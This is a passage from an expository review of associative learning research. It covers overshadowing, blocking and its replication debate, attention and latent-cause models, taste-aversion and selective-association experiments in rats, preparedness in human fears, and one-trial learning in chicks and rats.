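Kwok and colleagues suggest how the Rescorla-Wagner rule could account for one-trial overshadowing. Nausea lasts a long time, and a rat may recall each taste several times while it feels sick, so it may experience a single trial as a series of small events. In the table above, two such events would leave the light at 0.15 with the taste and 0.19 without it, so the taste would already overshadow the light. This explanation is less convincing for a brief tone and a brief shock, but experimenters have reported one-trial overshadowing outside taste experiments too.

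The effect may have a medical use. Some cancer patients come to feel sick at the sight of the clinic, and a strange-tasting food or drink just before chemotherapy can act as a "scapegoat" and reduce this nausea.

### Why changing the outcome can't reverse the ranking

When two cues occur together, *β* and the prediction error are the same for both, so the ratio of their gains equals the ratio of their *α* values. In the example, *α*_taste/*α*_light is 0.4/0.1, so the taste gains four times as much as the light, whatever the outcome is. An outcome half as salient would give gains of 0.2 and 0.05, and one twice as strong would give 0.8 and 0.2.

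This is a serious problem for the rule, because the ranking reverses in rats. They learn more about a taste if illness follows and more about lights and sounds if a shock follows, and no choice of *β* and *λ* can reproduce this reversal.

A researcher can avoid the problem by letting a cue's salience depend on the outcome. For example, the taste could have a salience of 0.4 for illness and 0.05 for shock, while the light has 0.1 for illness and 0.3 for shock. The rule then fits, but only because the researcher took these numbers from the results it was meant to explain. The rule describes how cues share credit given these saliences, but it doesn't explain why a rat has them.

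### Blocking

So far every cue has been new, but in ordinary life most cues are familiar. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, if one cue already predicts the outcome fully, the prediction error is zero, and a new cue that accompanies it gains no associative strength from a single event.

The psychologist Leon Kamin found evidence of this before the rule existed. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967), he describes training hungry rats to press a bar for food and then, while they pressed, presenting a noise, a light or both for three minutes, with a brief shock at the end. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin divided the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the cue had no effect, and a ratio of 0 means the rat stopped pressing. At the end he tested each group with the light alone.

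| Training, always with shock | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise 16 times, then noise and light together, 8 times | 0.45 |
| Noise 24 times, light never | 0.44 |
| Noise and light together, 8 times, then noise 16 times | 0.25 |

The rats in the top two rows all experienced the light with a shock eight times. Those that had already learned about the noise were no more afraid of the light than rats that had never encountered it. In this effect, called *blocking*, earlier learning about one cue prevents learning about another.

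Kamin first thought that the noise might hold the rats' attention so fully that they didn't notice the light. But when he first added the light, the median ratio of 153 trained rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15, before they could have learned anything from the shock that followed. The light had evidently disturbed their response to the noise. He then turned to the idea that the rats noticed the light but didn't learn about it because it was redundant when the noise already predicted the shock.

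By the same reasoning, a cat who has often burned herself on hot things should learn little about a strange house when she burns herself on a stove there. A kitten with the same burn but no such history might learn to fear the house.

### Two theories of attention

Salience is fixed in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but an animal's attention to a cue may change with experience. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend more to a cue that predicts an outcome better than the other cues present, and less to one that predicts it worse. Pearce and Hall (1980) proposed almost the opposite, that animals attend to cues whose consequences are still uncertain and stop attending once they know what to expect.

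Fixman and colleagues give a later version of the Pearce-Hall theory in which attention to a cue after an event is *γ* times the size of the prediction error, plus (1 − *γ*) times the previous attention. If *γ* is 0.5 and attention starts at 0.4, a wholly unexpected shock, with an error of 1, raises it to 0.7. Once the shock is fully predictable, the error is zero and attention halves with each event, to 0.35 and then about 0.18.

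There is evidence for both theories. A rat that has learned that a tone comes before a weak shock is slower to learn that the tone now comes before a strong one. Pearce and Hall's theory predicts this, because the rat has stopped attending to a tone whose outcome it can already predict. But when people have learned that one cue always predicts a particular outcome and another doesn't, they later learn faster about the reliable cue when a new outcome follows, as Mackintosh's theory predicts. Bach Lab's *Benchmark list* (2026) gives both findings a B, the third of its four grades. Bach Lab's *Associative Learning Benchmarks* defines a B as an effect that several laboratories have found, but only with particular procedures or only in people.

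Mike Le Pelley proposed a compromise that multiplies the two kinds of attention. Mackintosh's kind determines which cues are available for learning, and Pearce and Hall's kind determines how fast the animal learns about them.

In both original theories attention changes only after the outcome, so how the animal divides credit for an event depends on the attention each cue gained or lost before it. Suppose the cat burns herself in a kitchen that smells of fish, which has always meant dinner, while a cupboard that sometimes has food in it is open. Mackintosh's theory implies that she will learn more about the smell, while Pearce and Hall's implies that she will learn more about the cupboard. Under Pearce and Hall's theory she would also learn slowly about anything that has long been present without consequence, which is one possible reason familiar flavours are harder to turn into danger signals.

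Neither theory explains one-trial overshadowing. If all the cues are new, each gains strength in proportion to the attention it initially receives, regardless of which other cues are present, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

The two attention theories differ from the Rescorla-Wagner rule on the first trial of blocking, when a new light joins a noise that already predicts shock. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the rat learns nothing about the light even on that trial. The attention theories predict that it should learn something before its attention to the light falls, because it doesn't yet know that the light is redundant.

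Azorlosa and Cicala (1986), in *Blocking of conditioned suppression with 1 or 10 compound trials*, tested this with 18 rats. One group had 20 pairings of noise and shock, and the other had none. Then every rat received a single shock after noise and light together. When the light first came on later while the rats were drinking, both groups stopped. On the next three tests, the group with earlier noise training mostly kept drinking, while the other group remained wary. This favours the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The first test is probably not evidence against the rule, because in a companion experiment even rats that had never had the light paired with shock stopped drinking the first time they saw it.

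Mackintosh and his colleagues repeatedly failed to find blocking after a single trial with the added cue. Azorlosa and Cicala point out that in several of these experiments, the comparison rats hadn't learned about the added cue from one trial either, so there was no learning to block. This doesn't explain a 1983 experiment by Dickinson, Nicholas and Mackintosh, in which rats learned a good deal about the added cue in one trial despite their earlier training. The evidence on whether blocking occurs after one trial is still divided.

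### Does blocking replicate?

Kamin called blocking robust and easy to reproduce, and for decades explaining it was a standard test for theories of learning. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (2016), Maes, Boddez and colleagues reported 15 experiments with mice and rats, none of which found a statistically significant blocking effect. They had based their procedures on published experiments that had found blocking. The last experiment, with 60 animals, followed one of these as exactly as its published description allowed. Together, the results were about eight times as probable if there was no blocking as if there was.

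Maes and colleagues don't deny that blocking exists, but they suspect that journals have published successes more readily than failures, and that some of the successes had poor comparison groups. Kamin's comparison rats, for instance, had no shocks before the noise and light were presented together, so they differed from the blocked rats in their experience of shock as well as in what they knew about the noise. Maes and colleagues gave their comparison animals the same number of shocks as the blocked animals, but paired them with a different cue. Extra shocks don't always matter, though, since in Azorlosa and Cicala's companion experiment, a group of six rats that first received shocks without any signal still became afraid of the light.

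Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, argues that most of the failures were to be expected. In ten of the 15 experiments, the paired cues were both sounds or both lights. Animals may treat two similar cues as a single whole, and what they know about one cue then transfers poorly to the pair. In three other experiments, even the comparison animals hardly responded to the added cue, so the animals in the blocking group couldn't respond much less. The remaining two failures were both in mice. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* reports that blocking occurs in mice, but that a visual cue needs prolonged training before it can block another cue, even if the response to it has already levelled off.

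In their reply, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues point out that other laboratories had found blocking with two sounds or two lights. They also estimate that each of their ten experiments with similar cues had at least a 70% chance of detecting an effect of the published size. If so, the probability that all ten would miss it is at most about six in a million. But that figure depends on the published effect sizes being accurate, and they are probably too large if journals favour successes. A real blocking effect that is weaker than published would be consistent with both the successes and the failures.

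Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, criticises Maes and colleagues for the salience of the cues they chose, their use of several test trials and their reliance on one kind of comparison group. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* reports another failure to produce blocking, in people finding their way through a virtual maze.

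The University of Bonn's *New Preprint on 94 Empirical Benchmarks for Associative Learning Models* (2025) describes how 21 specialists reviewed the literature and graded 94 findings. In the May 2026 version of the list, Bach Lab gives both blocking and overshadowing an A, the second-highest grade. The lab notes that experimenters sometimes find the opposite of each effect, in which the companion cue strengthens learning, and that nobody fully knows why.

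Besides blocking, another finding supports the idea of a shared prediction error. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that two cues can lose strength even when a shock follows them every time. Suppose a tone and a light are trained separately until each predicts shock perfectly, with a strength of 1. If they then occur together before the same shock, their combined prediction is 2 and the prediction error is −1, so both should lose strength until they add up to 1. Experimenters looked for this loss because the theory predicted it, and found it in several species. But Bach Lab gives it only a B, because there have been few demonstrations and some failures.

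### Known situations and new ones

In all these models, an event changes the strengths of the cues that were present. In 2010 Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv proposed that an animal also judges whether the event belongs to a situation it already knows. They called such a situation a *latent cause*, because the animal can't observe it and has to infer it. The kitchen with the fire out could be one latent cause, and the kitchen with the fire lit another.

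Before looking at the details of a new event, the learner gives each known cause a prior probability in proportion to the number of earlier events it has assigned to that cause. It gives a new cause a prior of *c*/(*n* + *c*), where *n* is the number of earlier events and *c* is the *concentration parameter*. With *c* = 1 and four earlier events, this is 1/5. If the learner has assigned all four events to one cause, that cause gets the other 4/5. If it has assigned three to one cause and one to another, they get 3/5 and 1/5.

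Suppose a cat has napped on the stove four times without harm and assigned all four naps to the ordinary kitchen. The fifth time, she burns herself. She thinks a burn has a 1% chance in the ordinary kitchen and a 50% chance in a new situation she knows nothing about. Multiplying each prior by the chance of a burn gives 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for the ordinary kitchen and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for a new cause. The probability of a new cause is therefore 0.1/0.108, or about 93%, so she assigns the burn to a new cause.

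A second cat has burned herself on two of her four visits. To her, a burn is as likely in the ordinary kitchen as in an unknown situation, so a burn on the fifth visit leaves the probability of a new cause at 20%. She concludes that the kitchen is dangerous, and the latest burn strengthens that belief.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule implies the reverse, because the burn surprises the first cat more and so should add more to her fear of the kitchen. In the latent-cause model, a big enough surprise can lead her to assign the burn to a different situation, which leaves what she already believes unchanged. She can go on napping in the ordinary kitchen and be wary only when something suggests that the new situation has returned.

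The same reasoning applies when a danger seems to pass. If an animal learns in one room that a tone comes before a shock, and then hears the tone many times in a second room without a shock, its fear fades. The fear returns when the animal is back in the first room. Bach Lab gives this finding its highest grade, AA. The latent-cause explanation is that the animal assigned the safe tones to a new situation and never revised what it believed about the old one. A cat that has learned to fear lids might likewise get used to cold lids at a neighbour's house but still avoid the lids at home.

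Soto, Gershman and Niv published a related model in 2014 that could explain some failures to find blocking. If an animal attributes two similar sounds to the same latent cause, it should fear either one after the other has been paired with shocks, whatever the order of training. Most of the animals that Maes and colleagues trained with similar cues did respond strongly to the added cue. But Maes and colleagues object that under this model similar cues shouldn't overshadow each other, and in other experiments they have.

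The main weakness of latent-cause models is that their results depend heavily on *c*, which researchers usually choose to fit the data. With a *c* of 0.1 instead of 1, the first cat would assign a probability of only about 56% to a new cause. The value of *c* is an inductive bias that sets how readily the learner believes the world has changed. Even if the first cat is right that something new happened, she has experienced it only once, with the lid, the heat and the smell of fish all present. She still has to decide which of them would signal that it was happening again.

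## Taste, light, illness and shock in experiments on rats

The kind of harm a rat suffers helps determine which cue it associates with that harm. The psychologist John Garcia came across this in the 1950s while studying low doses of radiation, which seemed to have almost no effect on his rats except that they drank less. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, reports that this happened only in the radiation chamber, where their water came in plastic bottles. In their home cages, where the bottles were glass, they drank normally. Garcia and his colleagues suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste, so they tried water sweetened with saccharin in the chamber, and the rats' drinking fell sharply. Their 1955 report introduced conditioned taste aversion to the laboratory.

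The work convinced Garcia that two accepted principles of learning had exceptions. The first was that an outcome has to follow a cue promptly, and the second was that any noticeable cue can become a signal for any outcome. As evidence against the first, Garcia reports in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* that rats given a nauseating injection after drinking sweet water avoided the water almost as strongly when the injection came 30 minutes later as when it came immediately. Rats short of the vitamin thiamine came to drink more sweet water if a thiamine injection followed it, even half an hour later.

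### The bright-noisy-water experiment

In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) tested the second principle by giving thirsty rats flavoured water from a spout. Each lick also set off a light and a clicking sound, so the rats got all three cues by drinking. Each of four groups of ten rats received a different outcome: X-rays, lithium chloride, an immediate shock to the feet or a delayed shock. X-rays and lithium chloride make rats ill slowly, so the delayed shock was a check on whether any difference in learning was due to the delay rather than the illness.

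After several training trials, Garcia and Koelling tested the flavour separately from the light and clicks.

| Outcome in training | Flavoured water | Plain water with light and clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Rats avoided it | Rats drank it |
| Shock | Rats drank it | Rats avoided it |

The training fitted two lessons equally well: to avoid the flavour, or to avoid bright, noisy water. Which one the rats learned depended on whether illness or shock had hurt them.

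The crossover in the table rules out some simple explanations. If rats just found flavours more salient than lights, they would have learned more about the flavour after shock as well. If illness were just a more powerful punishment than shock, it would have produced a stronger aversion to the light and clicks too. Combining these explanations, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does, also fails, because rats would still learn more about the flavour after shock. As Domjan points out, the experiment is equally a discovery about lights, sounds and shock, although people usually remember it as one about taste and illness.

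What rats learn from harm seems to depend more on whether they feel it in the gut or on the skin than on how fast it comes on. Garcia and Koelling thought timing might play a part, because tastes and illness both build up and linger, whereas lights, clicks and shocks start and stop abruptly. But when Bowman (1976) inflated a small balloon in rats' stomachs after they drank a flavoured solution, the rats developed an aversion to the flavour even though the discomfort started within seconds and lasted only minutes. Other researchers varied the timing, strength and location of shocks to make them more like illness, and Garcia reports that this made no difference to what the rats learned.

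Several journals rejected the 1966 paper. Some reviewers thought it had too many treatments and others too few. Garcia and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or flavour. Again, shock made rats avoid pellets of a certain size, while illness made them avoid pellets of a certain flavour. A journal that had rejected the first paper promptly accepted the paper on this second experiment.

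Each rat in the 1966 experiment had several training trials, although textbooks often present the experiment as a firm demonstration that one bad experience is enough for learning. The experiment also had no control group whose harm was unconnected with drinking, so nobody could tell how much of the avoidance came from learning.

### Objections about controls

The psychologist M. E. Bitterman argued in *Science* in 1975 and 1976 that illness might make rats wary of saccharin, and shock might make them wary of buzzers, even if the rats had never experienced either pair together. Psychologists call this *pseudoconditioning*, because it looks like learning about a cue but doesn't depend on the cue being paired with illness or shock.

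Garcia replied that his 1955 experiment had already dealt with this. Some of its rats had drunk plain water instead of sweet water during the radiation, and they did not avoid saccharin afterwards. They avoided water, even though it was familiar. Garcia had wanted to point this out in 1955, but a colleague thought reviewers would already find the saccharin aversion hard to believe. In 1980 he told an audience of psychologists, "I am sick of pseudoconditioning." But his reply covered only taste and illness, one of the four combinations in the table, and gave no reason to think the shocked rats had learned anything about the light.

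Michael Domjan and Nancy Wilson had repeated the crossover in 1972 with a comparison group that received harmless injections of salt water. This group showed how much rats normally drink, but these rats had never been ill or shocked, so the comparison couldn't answer Bitterman's objection either.

In 1976, Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland made the objection more specific. Shock might make rats temporarily more sensitive to lights and sounds, and illness might make them temporarily more sensitive to tastes. If so, the shock or illness on one training trial could affect which cues a rat noticed on the next. This objection was harder to dismiss than a general complaint about controls, because these changes in sensitivity could produce the whole crossover without any special link between taste and illness.

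Van Miller and Domjan reported finding this *selective sensitisation* in 1981. They got some rats used to a spout that made a noise and others used to a spout that set off a light. Then they shocked the rats and let them choose between the spouts. The rats avoided the spout they weren't used to, although neither the noise nor the light had ever come before a shock. Rats that had received lithium 35 minutes earlier drank less of a new saccharin solution. Shock didn't make rats wary of the new taste, and illness didn't make them wary of the new light or noise.

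But the sensitisation was gone within five minutes of a shock and within six hours of a lithium injection. Garcia saw it as more evidence for his view. He argued that if a rat can connect a taste with illness hours later, it's no surprise that it becomes wary of new tastes when it feels ill and has no earlier taste to blame.

### The effect after one trial

Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment, also published in 1981, in which sensitisation could not explain the result. Each rat had one training trial, in which licking a spout produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by either an injection of lithium or a shock. The next day, each rat received the injection or shock it had not yet had. For the next three days, the rats went back into the apparatus without being harmed, so that they would lose any fear of the place itself. On the sixth day, they could drink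 from a spout that gave their original cue or from one that gave plain water.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Result on day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Light, then shock | Illness | Almost complete avoidance |
| Light, then illness | Shock | No sign of learning |
| Saccharin, then illness | Shock | Almost complete avoidance |
| Saccharin, then shock | Illness | No sign of learning |

Two further groups had the light or the saccharin followed by harmless injections, to show how much untrained rats would drink.

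Every rat in the table experienced both illness and shock, so neither outcome on its own can explain the difference between the groups. Sensitisation can't explain it either, because there was only one training trial, so it had no later trial to affect, and it would have worn off long before the test. Overshadowing is ruled out because no rat had both the light and the saccharin. That leaves the pairing of cue and harm as the explanation. A single event taught rats to avoid the taste only if illness followed it, and the light only if shock did.

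Rats might have connected the light with illness without drinking less. In 1984, Miller removed the spout and measured how long rats stayed near its usual place. He found the same crossover. In another experiment, he put saccharin directly into the rats' mouths through a tube and played bursts of noise, whatever the rats were doing. If shock had followed the noise, rats froze when they heard it again. If illness had followed the saccharin, they gaped, shook their heads and wiped their chins when they tasted it again. The noise did not produce these reactions in rats that had been ill, nor did the saccharin in rats that had been shocked.

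Miller and Domjan reported three experiments that gave rats both illness and shock, and Miller reported two more. These five experiments are good evidence that selective association is real and can appear after one trial. But few laboratories have run the complete crossover. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen such papers, including two from Garcia's group and five from his own, compared with about three thousand reports on taste aversion in general. He suggests that researchers interested in natural behaviour have little reason to run it, because those who study how animals choose food and those who study how animals escape predators don't need to compare illness with shock.

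### How weak are the other connections?

Evidence from half of the crossover can still show how hard it is for a rat to connect a sound with illness. Larsen and Hyde (1977), in *A comparison of learned aversions to gustatory and exteroceptive cues in rats*, were concerned that a flavour may overshadow a sound when a rat gets both together. They gave 24 rats 20 daily drinking sessions and made them ill on half of the days. For some rats, the flavour was the same every day, and only a clicking sound while they drank signalled illness. For others, the clicks were always present and the flavour was the signal.

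Rats for which a flavour predicted illness quickly learned to drink less of the flavoured liquid. Rats for which a clicking sound predicted illness drank as much on clicking days as on silent days, even after ten illnesses. The results were the same whether the illness came during the session or 45 minutes after it.

The second group also kept drinking flavoured water that made them ill half the time. When the illness came during the session, their drinking fell at first but then levelled off. When it came 45 minutes later, their drinking did not fall at all. So even a new flavour followed by illness does not always produce an aversion, at least if the same flavour is often harmless. Larsen and Hyde suggest this could protect rats from false alarms. Each group had only six rats, and nobody had reported the effect before.

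A rat might also learn that a sound comes before illness but fail to recall this when tested. Schachtman, Kasprow and Miller (1984), in *Reminder treatments do not alleviate cue-to-consequence deficits*, looked for such memories. In their first experiment, some rats heard a tone from shortly before a lithium injection, which made them ill, until half an hour after it. Others had sugar water for the same period. Four days later, all the rats were given sugar water, and the tone came on after they started drinking. Rats that had been made ill after sugar water drank an average of 1.2 millilitres, while those made ill after the tone drank about 17, roughly as much as rats that had received the tone and the illness two hours apart.

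In the same laboratory, one shock was enough to make rats afraid of this tone, so they could hear it. Schachtman and colleagues tried to bring back any memory of the tone and the illness by giving some rats the tone again, or another dose of lithium, before the test. Similar reminders had revived responses to cues that seemed to have been blocked or overshadowed, but here they had no effect in any of six experiments. Most likely, the rats hadn't learned much about the tone in the first place.

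Schachtman and colleagues cite indirect evidence that rats can also connect sounds with illness, such as experiments testing whether a sound could block learning about another cue. The evidence that rats connect tastes with pain is stronger. Dwyer et al. report that rats reliably drink less of a flavour after experimenters have paired it with footshock or a painful injection, though the procedures differ a good deal from those in the crossover experiments. Selective association is therefore best understood as a large difference in how easily rats learn different associations, rather than a list of things they can and can't learn.

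Garcia also thought the rats learned something different in each case. A flavour followed by shock becomes a warning, while one followed by illness becomes disgusting. A rat that tastes the disgusting flavour again gapes and rubs its chin on the floor. How much a rat drinks doesn't show which of these it has learned.

### When taste helps other cues

A strong taste can overshadow a weaker cue, but Garcia and his colleagues found cases in which it instead strengthened learning about the weaker cue, an effect they called *potentiation*.

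Claire Palmerino, Kenneth Rusiniak and Garcia showed this in 1980 with a single training trial. Rats that smelled an odour without a distinctive taste learned to avoid it if illness came immediately, but not if it came 30 minutes later. When the odour came with a taste, rats later avoided the odour alone, even if illness had come two hours after it.

Potentiation can also affect how broadly an animal applies what it learns. In a 1976 experiment, hawks ate a black mouse and then received an injection that made them ill. Afterwards they refused both black and white mice. If the black mouse had also tasted different, they backed away from the next black mouse on sight but eagerly ate white ones. The unusual taste had helped them learn about the colour, so they avoided only black mice.

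### Inborn or learned?

John Locke described a taste aversion in the 1700 edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. In his example, a man who once made himself sick on honey feels queasy at the mere mention of it, and knows why. Locke added that if the sickness had happened when the man was a small child, he would have forgotten it and everyone would have thought his disgust was inborn.

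In 1974, Thomas Testa raised a similar possibility about the rats, that their bias might come from experience rather than evolution. An adult rat has eaten hundreds of meals before it enters an experiment. Each meal involved a taste followed by feelings in the gut, while sights and sounds were more often followed by events outside the body. The rat might have learned from this which kinds of cue go with which kinds of outcome, much as someone who has opened several bags of marbles learns that each bag holds a single colour.

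One way to test this would be to raise rats so that lights predicted illness as often as tastes did, but that would be very difficult. In 1980, Greg Gemberling, Domjan and Abram Amsel instead tested five-day-old pups, which had hardly any experience. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the experimenters used the feel of smooth cardboard under them in place of light and sound. Some pups felt the cardboard and others had saccharin trickled into their mouths, and then each pup received either a shock or lithium.

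The experimenters then measured how much saccharin each pup swallowed, or how long it stayed on cardboard when the other half of the floor was towelling. Illness made the pups avoid saccharin but not cardboard, and shock made them avoid cardboard but not saccharin. In 1982, Gemberling and Domjan found nearly the same pattern in pups only one day old.

These results make Testa's explanation unlikely, at least for rats' basic bias towards connecting tastes with illness and outside cues with shock. A one-day-old pup has suckled, but it has had very little time to learn what usually follows a meal. Because the pups couldn't see or hear, the experiments don't show whether their bias already covered lights and sounds. Experience may also strengthen or refine the bias in adult rats.

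The experiments also do not rule out learning before birth. Unborn rats swallow the fluid around them, which can carry flavours from their mother's food. This could explain the results only if fetuses experience tastes followed by internal discomfort more often than by pain on the skin, and nobody has shown that they do. Domjan considers a strong genetic basis more plausible. A decisive test would have to control what the pups experienced in the womb as well as after birth.

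Unlike adults, the newborn pups avoided saccharin only if the lithium injection came straight after it, not if it came 30 or 90 minutes later. They also learned about the cardboard only if they were on it when the shock came, not if the shock came just after they had left.

So rats are biased towards blaming tastes for illness before they are old enough to connect the two over a delay. In 1977, Samuel Revusky proposed that rats can blame a meal for an illness hours later because they don't treat sights and sounds as possible causes, and so ignore most of what happens in between. This bias may well help, but the pups already had it and still failed to learn when the delay was half an hour. Domjan and his colleagues found that the ability to learn over a delay develops at about the same age as other forms of short-term memory.

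### Preparedness and human fears

Martin Seligman made selective association part of a broader theory in 1970. He proposed that evolution has made each species *prepared* to learn some connections, *unprepared* for others and *contraprepared* for the rest. An animal learns a prepared connection quickly, sometimes from one event, and loses it slowly. It needs many trials to learn a contraprepared connection, if it learns it at all. For rats, the connection between taste and illness would be prepared, and the connection between sound and illness would be contraprepared.

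The next year Seligman applied the idea to human phobias. Many people intensely fear snakes, spiders or heights, but few intensely fear electrical sockets or hammers, though these injure many people today. Öhman and Mineka (2001) built on this in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposing that people have an evolved "fear module". They argue that ancient threats activate it especially easily and automatically, that conscious thought has little control over it, and that it has its own brain circuitry centred on the amygdala, which is involved in responding to threats.

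In 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed videos to rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory. Monkeys that watched another monkey react with terror to a toy snake became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the same reaction to flowers did not become afraid of flowers. Past encounters with snakes can't explain the difference, because none of the monkeys had seen a snake before.

The evidence from people is weaker. Starting in the 1970s, Arne Öhman and his colleagues showed people pictures of snakes and spiders, or of harmless things such as flowers, and paired some pictures with mild shocks. They measured fear by small changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, caused by sweating. After the shocks stopped, people's responses to snakes and spiders lasted longer than their responses to the harmless things. But in a 2018 review, Fredrik Åhs and colleagues found that only 10 of 27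 tests of this effect were statistically significant, and concluded that the effect replicated poorly.

In *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice argues that counting successes in this way is misleading because small studies often miss real effects. After correcting some errors, he counts 11 significant results out of 26. If there were no effect, only about one test in twenty should be significant by chance, so researchers would have had to run about 220 tests to get 11 significant results. Selective reporting and flexible analysis could explain some of the difference. But without a real effect, the significant p-values should also be spread evenly below 0.05, and Del Giudice found that they were concentrated near zero, as expected if the effect is real.

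The effect is probably small, though. Del Giudice estimates that it accounts for about 1% of the relevant variation in people's responses when studies from Öhman's own group are excluded. A study would need 100 to 230 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the typical study had 54. He thinks preparedness may be too weak to explain why people develop phobias, and recommends a large study with a plan registered in advance.

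A small effect might also have little to do with ancient threats. As evidence against a special advantage for such threats, Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) cite a 1989 experiment in which Kenneth Hugdahl and Bjørn Helge Johnsen used pictures of guns pointed at the viewer. Several studies have also found that people quickly lose their conditioned fear of snake and spider pictures when an experimenter tells them there will be no more shocks. This is hard to reconcile with a fear module that conscious thought barely influences.

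Even pleasant pictures can produce lasting fear if they are paired with shocks. Stussi's *Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases* (2025) combined four earlier experiments with 247 people. Participants saw threatening pictures (angry faces or snakes), pleasant ones (babies, happy faces or erotic images) and neutral ones. One picture of each kind came with a mild shock on five of its seven appearances. After the shocks stopped, people kept responding longer to the threatening and pleasant pictures than to the neutral ones. The data were about 20 times as likely if threatening and pleasant pictures had the same effect as if their effects differed. Stussi proposes that people hold on to what they learn about anything that matters to them, good or bad.

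The participants in these experiments received several shocks, so the results may not apply to learning from a single event. Most of the picture experiments also compare different pictures using only one kind of harm, whereas Garcia and Koelling used two. They therefore can't distinguish a special connection between snakes and pain from a general tendency to learn more persistently about snakes. To show selective association in people, an experimenter would need a second outcome that led people to learn more about the flowers than about the snakes.

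## Laboratory experiments on how widely a lesson spreads

Rats readily associate tastes with illness and lights with shocks, but how many other tastes or lights they will avoid afterwards is a separate question. This spread is easier to measure after a single event if the animal has almost no prior experience. Newly hatched chicks are convenient because they can see and walk on their first day, and they peck at nearly any small object held in front of them.

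### One bitter bead

*Role of Glycogenolysis in Memory and Learning* (Gibbs, 2016) describes the usual procedure with domestic chicks. The experimenter shows a day-old chick clean red and blue beads to check that it will peck at both. Then, for ten seconds, she holds out a red bead coated with a bitter liquid. The chick pecks once or twice and turns away in disgust. Later it mostly refuses a clean red bead but keeps pecking at a blue one.

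The clean beads at the start may have helped the chick by giving it a chance to learn that blue was safe. Aoki, Izawa and colleagues (2000) left this step out in *Accurate Visual Memory of Colors in Controlling the Pecking Behavior of Quail Chicks*. Their quail chicks had never seen a bead before they pecked at a bitter green one. The chicks could have linked the bitter taste to the bead's colour, its size, the place where it appeared or even the experimenter's hand.

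The chicks mainly blamed the colour. Up to an hour later, at least 80% of them refused a clean green bead, but only about 20% refused a yellow one. Around 10% of untrained chicks also ignored a yellow bead, so the lesson had hardly spread to yellow. A day later the trained chicks still avoided green, but more than half of them now refused yellow too. Most still pecked at beads stuck to a card on the cage floor, so they hadn't just become timid.

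Aoki and colleagues then tested colours that were more alike. Fifteen minutes after tasting a bitter green bead, 55% of the chicks that refused green pecked at a yellowish-green bead. Over the next day, chicks became less likely to tell the colours apart in all four comparisons, though only one of these declines was statistically significant. The lesson did not spread to new settings in the same way. About a third of chicks refused a green bead on a stick but pecked at one on the floor, and this share changed little over the day. The chicks may have forgotten the exact shade, or remembered it but stopped relying on it.

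Chicks don't use every visible feature this well. In *Accurate memory for colour but not pattern contrast in chicks*, Osorio, Jones and Vorobyev found that chicks remembered a colour accurately but not a pattern's contrast. Chicks can also learn to avoid a smell instead of a colour. In *Odour and colour as cues for taste-avoidance learning in domestic chicks*, chicks learned to avoid a bitter drink that had both a colour and a smell. If the smell was almond, but not if it was vanilla, they later refused water with that smell, whatever its colour, and drank water without it.

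A chick that refuses a bead after one bitter peck may be relying on several memories. Patterson and Rose (1992), in *Memory in the Chick*, report that damage to one area of the brain impaired chicks' ability to tell the bitter bead from others by colour. Earlier work had found that chicks with damage there after training still avoided the bead. Patterson and Rose suggest that these chicks were using other features of the bead, stored elsewhere in the brain. If so, a single peck can teach a chick several lessons, some broader than others, and a test of colour alone will miss the rest.

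### Shocked on arrival

The chick sees the bead before tasting it, but a rat in a new box may have no comparable experience of the box before it is shocked. *The temporal dynamics of retention of a context memory* describes the *immediate-shock deficit*, in which a rat shocked immediately after entering an unfamiliar box later shows almost no fear of it. In 1990 Michael Fanselow reported that rats that had visited the box the day before did learn from an immediate shock, and froze when they returned.

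*Neuronal Ensembles Organize Activity to Generate Contextual Memory* reports that rats fail to connect a new box with a shock if the shock comes less than about 24 seconds after they enter. The longer an adult rat spends in the box before the shock, the more it fears the box afterwards.

The usual explanation is that a box, unlike a tone, has many features, such as its floor, walls, smell and lighting, and a rat has to explore before it can combine these into a memory of one place. If the shock comes first, the rat has no such memory to connect it with. A rat that explored the day before can recognise the box from a few features and connect the shock with the whole place. *Remote memory in a Bayesian model of context fear conditioning (BaconREM)* builds this into a simulated animal that samples the features of its surroundings one at a time. The animal can learn to fear a place only once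 it is confident enough about where it is, which takes much less time on a second visit.

A learner can't blame a feature it hasn't yet represented, but it can blame something else. In *One-trial context fear conditioning with immediate shock* (2000), which used 120 rats, an immediate shock made rats strongly afraid of cues from the journey to the box. By the same logic, a cat dropped straight onto a hot stove in a strange house may learn a lot about the person carrying her and very little about the kitchen.

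The deficit isn't always complete. In the same experiments, the animals showed some fear of permanent features of the box. In other experiments, with 208 rats, an immediate two-second shock of one milliamp produced fear of the box, while a shock half as strong produced almost none. A rat may notice a feature or two in its first moments in the box, and a strong shock may be enough to make it fear them.

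Earlier exposure to a box helps a rat learn to fear it, although familiar flavours are usually harder to turn into danger signals than new ones. The difference may be that a rat gets a fairly complete impression of a flavour from the first mouthful, so more mouthfuls mostly teach it that the flavour is harmless. A first visit to a box also teaches the rat that the box is harmless, but it lets the rat form a memory of the box that it can later link to danger.

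### What makes a lesson wider or narrower

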